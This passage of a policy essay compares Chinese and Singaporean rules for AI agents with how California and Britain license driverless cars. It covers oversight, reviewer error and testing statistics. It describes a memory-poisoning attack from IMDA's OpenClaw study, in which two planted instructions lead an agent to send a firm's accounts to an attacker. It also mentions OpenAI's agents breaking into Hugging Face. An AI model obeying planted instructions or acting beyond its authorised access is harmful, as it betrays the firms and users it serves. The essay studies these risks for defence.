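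The document also says that users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. Users don't approve these actions in advance, so the final say presumably means that they can find out what the agent did and stop or reverse it. A user can easily undo a calendar entry but may not be able to recover a payment sent to a thief. The final say would be much more meaningful if the agencies barred agents from taking irreversible actions on their own.

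Authorisation can mean just as little. Meng points out that users of agents like OpenClaw often give only vague consent, such as by granting access to a whole computer. Some companies' terms treat the agent as the user's legal representative, so everything it does counts as the user's own act. A user could therefore have the final say in principle and still be liable for a decision they never saw.

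The three classes also do little to protect third parties. If a government office uses an agent to help decide on permits, the user is presumably the official, and the applicant has no final say. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's place at an Australian gym might have approved the cancellation if it had asked him. Other parts of the document address harm to third parties, including fraud, privacy violations and automated attacks.

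### Filing, testing and recall

The agencies plan stricter controls for sensitive sectors and key industries. The CAC and the regulator for each sector would decide where organisations may use agents. They could require testing, recalls and filing, which means registering a product with the authorities. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

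It supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but does not list the sensitive sectors. The kitchen-fitter's assistant would probably count as office software, even though it can empty the firm's bank account. The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act has the same gap.

The power to recall an agent would be valuable because some faults appear only in use. It would achieve much less for software like OpenClaw, which people have already copied. The document separately encourages companies and universities to develop open-source agents.

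### Whether the document is binding

Commentators describe the document's legal force in different ways. Meng writes that it gives companies clear boundaries and "enforcement bases". Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI use* says the mainland's framework is more prescriptive than Hong Kong's, with several agencies to enforce it. But Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the Implementation Opinions a policy document and says China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

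The document does not appear to be binding by itself. It sets no penalties and no date on which duties begin. Much of it directs officials to study, explore or develop something, and the agencies are to apply filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". An agency would therefore need another legal basis to punish a company.

Such a basis often exists, because China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already apply to AI systems, as do its rules on algorithms and generated content, according to Legal 500. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against companies for violations such as failing to file their AI services or label AI-generated material. Reed Smith is right about enforcement if its "framework" includes these older rules.

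Other documents from the same months can be confused with the policy on agents. Rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, but they are separate from that policy. A national standards committee issued security guidelines for agents on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The law firm Morrison Foerster classes guides of this type as practical guidance, not binding regulation.

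One set of Chinese rules depends partly on how autonomous a system is. Since March 2026, organisations that develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health have had to submit the work to outside experts for ethical review. This requirement can apply during research, before a product is released, when the American and European rules are weakest. It might not cover a hacking test like OpenAI's, which is not obviously a setting with risks to safety or health.

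The Implementation Opinions may also influence companies without binding them. A company that needs the CAC to accept its next filing has good reason to follow the agency's stated wishes, much as American developers have reason to co-operate with a voluntary review.

### Wide adoption as a goal

The Chinese document promotes agents at least as much as it restricts them. It lists 19 areas of use, including factories, schools, hospitals and courts, and suggests using agents to dispatch electricity, review evidence and co-ordinate rescues. It follows a wider government plan from August 2025. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), that plan aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

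A reasonable argument for moving quickly is that agents could do a lot of good, such as by giving earlier flood warnings or helping rural patients understand test results, and waiting for perfect safeguards would delay those benefits. But the 70% target measures use, and the Implementation Opinions set no comparable figure for safety. Officials who have to meet the target may find it hard to conclude that an agent is unsuited to a particular job.

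Geopolitechs summarises China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's top-down choice of priorities with Singapore's bottom-up approach. Singapore wants adoption too, but under its framework each organisation chooses its own uses and should first consider whether an agent is suitable at all.

### Whether people can oversee agents

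Both documents assume that a person will notice a bad action and stop it. Suppose a firm's agents take 2,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours, or slightly more than two people's working days. If 2% of the actions were irreversible, reviewing just those 40 would take 20 minutes.

This is the best argument for using reversibility to decide where to put checkpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that even 2% may be too high. It examined how customers' agents used tools through the company's public interface and estimated that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. But an AI model judged which actions were irreversible, often without knowing what happened next, and an action that looks harmless on its own may have permanent effects.

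Someone still has to identify the 40 actions correctly. If the agent does this itself, one misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask about it. For example, an agent that mistakes the only copy of a contract for a duplicate will classify deleting it as routine tidying. Attaching the checkpoint to the tool is safer, because every payment or permanent deletion then needs approval whatever the agent believes. This is difficult for a computer-use agent, which does everything through one general permission.

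Reviewing single actions can also miss a harm that takes several steps. IMDA's OpenClaw study describes an attacker who plants two instructions in an agent's memory at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports. The second is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each sounds reasonable, but together they lead the agent to send the firm's accounts to the attacker. To catch this, a reviewer would need to know where the backup was and why the agent was using it.

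Even when reviewers are shown the action that needs checking, they may wrongly approve it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 breast scans into standard categories with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. All groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

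These rates come from radiologists reading scans and may not carry over to people approving an agent's actions. Still, the radiologists were trained professionals with the evidence in front of them, and nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. A useful agent would make far fewer mistakes, which might make its users even less watchful.

In Anthropic's study of records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 previous sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

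Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, and supervising this way may be a better use of a skilled programmer's time. But the records do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments or missed the worst mistakes. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning. Interrupting works only before an action is complete, so even experts need to approve irreversible actions in advance.

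The radiology figures suggest that better reviewers would prevent more mistakes than better software. The firm's agents would take 10,000 irreversible actions in a working year of 250 days. If 1% of these, or 100, are mistakes, and the software sends 95% of irreversible actions to a reviewer, a reviewer who catches 20% of the mistakes she sees would stop 19 a year. Software that classified every action correctly would raise that to 20, but a reviewer who caught 45% would stop about 43 with the same software.

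In this example, better reviewing helps far more than better classification, though even the better reviewer misses most of the mistakes. The result assumes that missed actions are no worse than the others, which may be false if the agent does the sorting. The example also shows why firm limits should come before approval, since a payment cap applies to every payment, including those a tired reviewer would have accepted.

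An organisation can test its reviewers by adding deliberate mistakes to the requests they see and counting how many of those mistakes they reject. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Testing reviewers this way would resolve the ambiguity in IMDA's records, because a low rejection rate is reassuring only if reviewers also catch the planted mistakes. The mistakes would have to be realistic, and the software would have to block any that a reviewer approved.

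### What each country could take from the other

Singapore's framework is much more useful than China's to someone setting up an agent. It explains how to restrict permissions, what to ask a reviewer and how to test whether the agent waits for an answer. China's document has little of this detail, but unlike Singapore's, it proposes letting regulators prohibit certain uses and order the recall of faulty agents, once they have the legal basis to do so.

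British regulators see less need for special rules. Poultney (2026) reports that four of them said organisations deploying agents remain responsible for complying with existing law.

Singapore could adopt a rule that users may not delegate certain decisions, which would protect people who approve too readily. China could use Singapore's checks on reviewers to help make the user's "final say" meaningful in practice. Before an organisation lets an agent move large sums or take actions that affect people's health, both countries could also require it to show how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch.

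## Driverless cars and the licensing of machines that act on their own

Singapore and China both rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes, but a person cannot approve every action a driverless taxi takes. The taxi steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, and a wrong decision can kill someone in seconds. Regulators therefore have to decide beforehand whether to allow it on the road without a driver. California already licenses such cars and Britain is preparing to, so their experience helps to show whether governments could license AI agents in the same way.

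### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes a company test its cars with a driver, then without one, before it can offer them to the public. The table lists the main requirements for ordinary cars, from the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the detailed rules in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

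| Stage | Who is in the car | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver who can take over immediately | A testing permit and a safety case |
| Testing without a driver | Nobody in the driver's seat; members of the public may ride free | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a constant link to remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Public service | Passengers, who may pay if the state's Public Utilities Commission also agrees | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, a safety case for public service, and proof that the company can pay for injuries and damage |

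A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence", that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. It has to cover the hardware, the software, cybersecurity and how the company runs its fleet. The DMV can consult outside experts about it, and approves public service only if it judges from the company's testing that the risk is reasonable.

The company must also specify the conditions the car can handle, such as types of road, weather and hours of the day, and certify that it cannot drive itself outside them. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They limit a car roughly as an action space limits an agent. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to add a new area or type of road, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, needs new approval and another 25,000 miles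 of testing.

Software updates are not on the list of changes that need approval. The DMV can suspend a company for adding a self-driving function it never disclosed, but the company can otherwise rewrite the program that makes every decision on the road. This is reasonable because updates also repair faults, and a long wait for approval would keep the faulty version on the road. But it means the DMV licenses a company and a set of conditions more than a particular piece of software.

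### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), another vehicle hit her on a crossing and she fell into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

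The DMV said that Cruise showed its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the DMV acted partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the full details.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for testing without a driver on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it was effectively back at the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

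Pulling over after a crash is normally the right thing to do, and engineers can make a car check for a trapped person first. The withheld information was a more serious problem for the DMV, which depends on companies for most of its evidence. A licence is useful here because a company that conceals information can lose its business, whereas California's lawsuit against OpenAI may discourage disclosure.

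### Restricting Waymo without stopping it

The DMV's rules now also let it restrict part of a service. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from running driverless cars on California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. In one case, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed section of road.

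Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It has now paused driverless freeway rides in all its American markets but still carries passengers on city streets.

Keeping the cars off some roads is a better response than ignoring the problem or banning them. Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents that Waymo described, and its cars may be safer than human drivers on other roads, so removing them everywhere could cause more crashes than it prevented. Waymo also knows that before it can return, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Anthropic's competitors never got comparable information about the June withdrawal of Fable 5.

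The DMV can impose such a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then demand a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days. The restriction applies in the meantime, so a company may lose some business to a mistaken order. For less urgent problems, the department normally has to give 30 days' notice.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

California judges a driverless car by whether its risk is unreasonable, but doesn't specify how safe the car must be. In Britain, section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

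A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes in a given distance and careful ones have 40. A car that had 60 would prevent 40 crashes if it replaced average drivers, but it would still fail the British test. A strict benchmark can therefore lead to more deaths while engineers work to meet it. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled this trade-off. In nearly all its scenarios, allowing cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect.

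Even so, the stricter benchmark is defensible. A passenger may accept the risk of an average driver, but a cyclist beside the car has not agreed to it. Driverless cars would also replace some journeys by careful drivers or by train, which would make the roads more dangerous if the cars were only slightly safer than the average driver.

The British government published draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher, partly to match a planned international regulation and partly because nobody has defined a higher standard. Ten principles describe how the car should behave, for example by anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and taking particular care around children and cyclists. The department also describes a behaviour test that British officials have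 adapted from the one driving examiners use.

An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a driving test because the examiner can take much else for granted. Someone who drives well for forty minutes will almost certainly also recognise a road closure marked with a parked lorry and a few cones, even if none came up in the test. Software might pass the same test and then drive straight into the closure. Examiners therefore need to test a driverless car in many more situations than they would a learner, including unusual ones. AI agents pose the same problem because a model that passes an accountancy exam may still lack the common sense of a junior bookkeeper.

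### How much of the British law is working

The main licensing system is not yet in force. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported in October 2026 that the government was still analysing responses to the draft. Parliament must then approve the final version before the Act allows the government to authorise any vehicle under the new system. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, published in 2025, said the government planned to have the remaining legislation ready by the second half of 2027.

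Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxis under a separate pilot scheme. Nobody had used the scheme by September, when Uber and the British company Wayve started London's first robotaxi service. Popa's (2026) *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* explains that they licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs, which legally need a human driver. Other companies hope to go further next year. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo plans to open to the public in London, and Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that Freenow wants to introduce fully driverless taxis made by the Chinese company Baidu.

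The pilot scheme gives local people some say. The national government grants the permit, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, which runs the city's transport network. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends that Transport for London take over licensing altogether. It raises concerns about congestion, disabled passengers and drivers' jobs as well as crashes. No comparable body represents the people whom an AI agent might email, reject for a job or attack.

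### Why testing cannot prove that a car is safe

Ideally, regulators would have proof that a car is safe before they allow it on the road without a human driver. Test driving can't provide that proof for fatal accidents, because human drivers cause them too rarely for a short test to show whether the car is as safe.

Suppose a car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile. If each mile carries the same small risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

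e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If driverless cars travel 1 million miles without a death, their true death rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, the 95% upper bound.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, used the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, to calculate how much testing driverless cars would need. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, they would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 60,000 miles a day and need about twelve and a half years to travel that far.

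The car would also have to be much safer than a human driver to pass. At exactly the human rate, the company could expect three deaths over 275 million miles, so the car would have only a 5% chance of finishing with no deaths. A car twice as safe would still fail more than three times out of four. If one death occurred, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need roughly 8.8 billion miles.

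California's 50,000 miles are very few compared with these figures. A perfect record over that distance is compatible with a death rate 5,500 times the human one. The requirement is still useful because it can expose a car that regularly misses red lights or needs its test driver to step in, but it provides almost no evidence about the car's death rate.

Companies can add evidence from simulations, test tracks and less serious events. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate over a much shorter distance. California also collects data on hard braking. But using this evidence to predict deaths requires assuming that a car that brakes smoothly and has few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. That is plausible for most causes of death but could be badly wrong for an unusual one, such as a car pulling over with a person underneath it.

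Some of the evidence can therefore come only from deployment. If 3,900 cars each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about a year. The British government reached a similar conclusion when it decided against a numerical safety target. It does not expect small trials to produce enough data for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and it will have to monitor the cars after authorising them.

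Testing driverless cars on public roads exposes people to risks they never agreed to take. This can be justified if the earlier evidence is good, the number of cars is small, and the regulator can stop them quickly when something goes wrong. Staged permits are a reasonable way to meet these conditions because they increase the public's exposure only as the evidence grows.

### What Waymo's record shows

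Waymo has produced the best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. The British government cites the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The study compares crashes up to January 2025 involving Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel to those of human drivers in the same places and on similar roads.

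The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). The Department for Transport reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes across all crash types, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The serious-injury figure is less precise than the others because such crashes are rare.

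These differences are large, and bias alone seems unlikely to explain them. But the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. The crash data came from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them to some extent. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also found large reductions, although it too used data from Waymo.

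The results compare Waymo with human drivers in general, so they do not directly show that it meets Britain's standard of careful driving. The London Assembly Transport Committee also doubts that studies of American cities will apply to London's more complicated streets. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the cars arrived there and questioned the companies' safety claims.

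The study is too small to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and would have a better than even chance of causing none. The cars' excellent record on city streets was also poor evidence of how they would handle freeway roadworks, which have recently caused trouble. Waymo began public freeway service in California in November 2025, ten months after the study's data end, and a year later the state banned its driverless cars from freeways.

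### Whether the comparison holds for AI agents

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki's comparison of powerful AI to the car was optimistic. Mary Cummings, an engineer who has advised the American road safety regulator, makes a less comforting one in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argues that driverless cars and language models both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation, and can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues worry much less about specialised agents such as self-driving cars than about very capable general ones.

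Their distinction matters for licensing because driving is a bounded task. An examiner can list most of what a car has to do, and police reports show how often people do it badly. The kitchen-fitter's assistant might pay an invoice, answer a complaint and reorganise her files in the same hour, and nobody collects figures on how often small-business owners get these things wrong. A regulator could deal with this by licensing particular jobs. Banks know roughly how often businesses pay fraudsters, for instance, so a licence for making payments could use that rate as its benchmark.

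Ordinary mistakes in a job like this would be much easier to measure than deaths on the road. By the same formula, a provider would need 30,000 payments without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 went wrong. A provider with 10,000 customers who each made three payments a day could collect that evidence in a day.

The formula works only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker will try to make sure they don't. Most hazards on the road are accidental, such as a child running after a ball. But an attacker can send an agent thousands of slightly different emails and keep using the one that works, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 could rise to nearly 100 percent. California requires car companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, but for an agent that reads messages from strangers, resistance to attack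 would have to be a central part of the test.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same assistant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of losing £9,000 to a thief. If the failures are independent, about one firm loses money on an average day. If they come from one shared flaw, nothing happens for 27 years on average, and then every firm loses £9,000 on the same day, £90 million in total. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a three-month trial would almost certainly miss the shared flaw.

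Driverless cars can share faults too. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure, and one software fault led to the June recall of nearly the whole fleet. But a car can only hit what is near it, and a company can introduce cars city by city, whereas a model provider can switch millions of agents to a new version overnight. A regulator could require providers to release each version to a small share of customers first, which would at least limit the damage from faults that show up quickly.

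Evidence about an old model may also not apply to its replacement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a licence that took a year to earn would apply to a model that customers had already stopped using. For driverless cars, California approves the company and the operating conditions, then monitors the results. This would suit agents better than approving each model from the beginning, but the rules on updates would need to be stricter, because a new model can change an agent's behaviour far more than a typical software fix changes a car's. A reasonable minimum would be a fixed set of tests before each update, including attacks on the agent.

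A licence also needs someone to hold it. Waymo runs its own fleet, so the DMV can order changes and expect Waymo to make them. OpenAI and Meta could hold licences for the agents they run. Nobody could hold a licence for every copy of OpenClaw, but banks could refuse large payments from unlicensed agents.

One of California's newer rules would be particularly useful for agents. Emergency officials can tell a car company to keep out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no such number to call and waited days to learn whose agents they were. Regulators could require an AI company to run a similar line for organisations its agents are disrupting, and to withdraw the agents while it investigates.

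Staged licensing works for cars because early failures harm only the people directly involved. The woman whom a Cruise car dragged was terribly hurt, but regulators could learn from the crash and delay the next stage. A small, closely monitored release is likewise a sensible way to test whether an AI assistant pays the right supplier, but it cannot be the way to test whether a system can cause a catastrophe.
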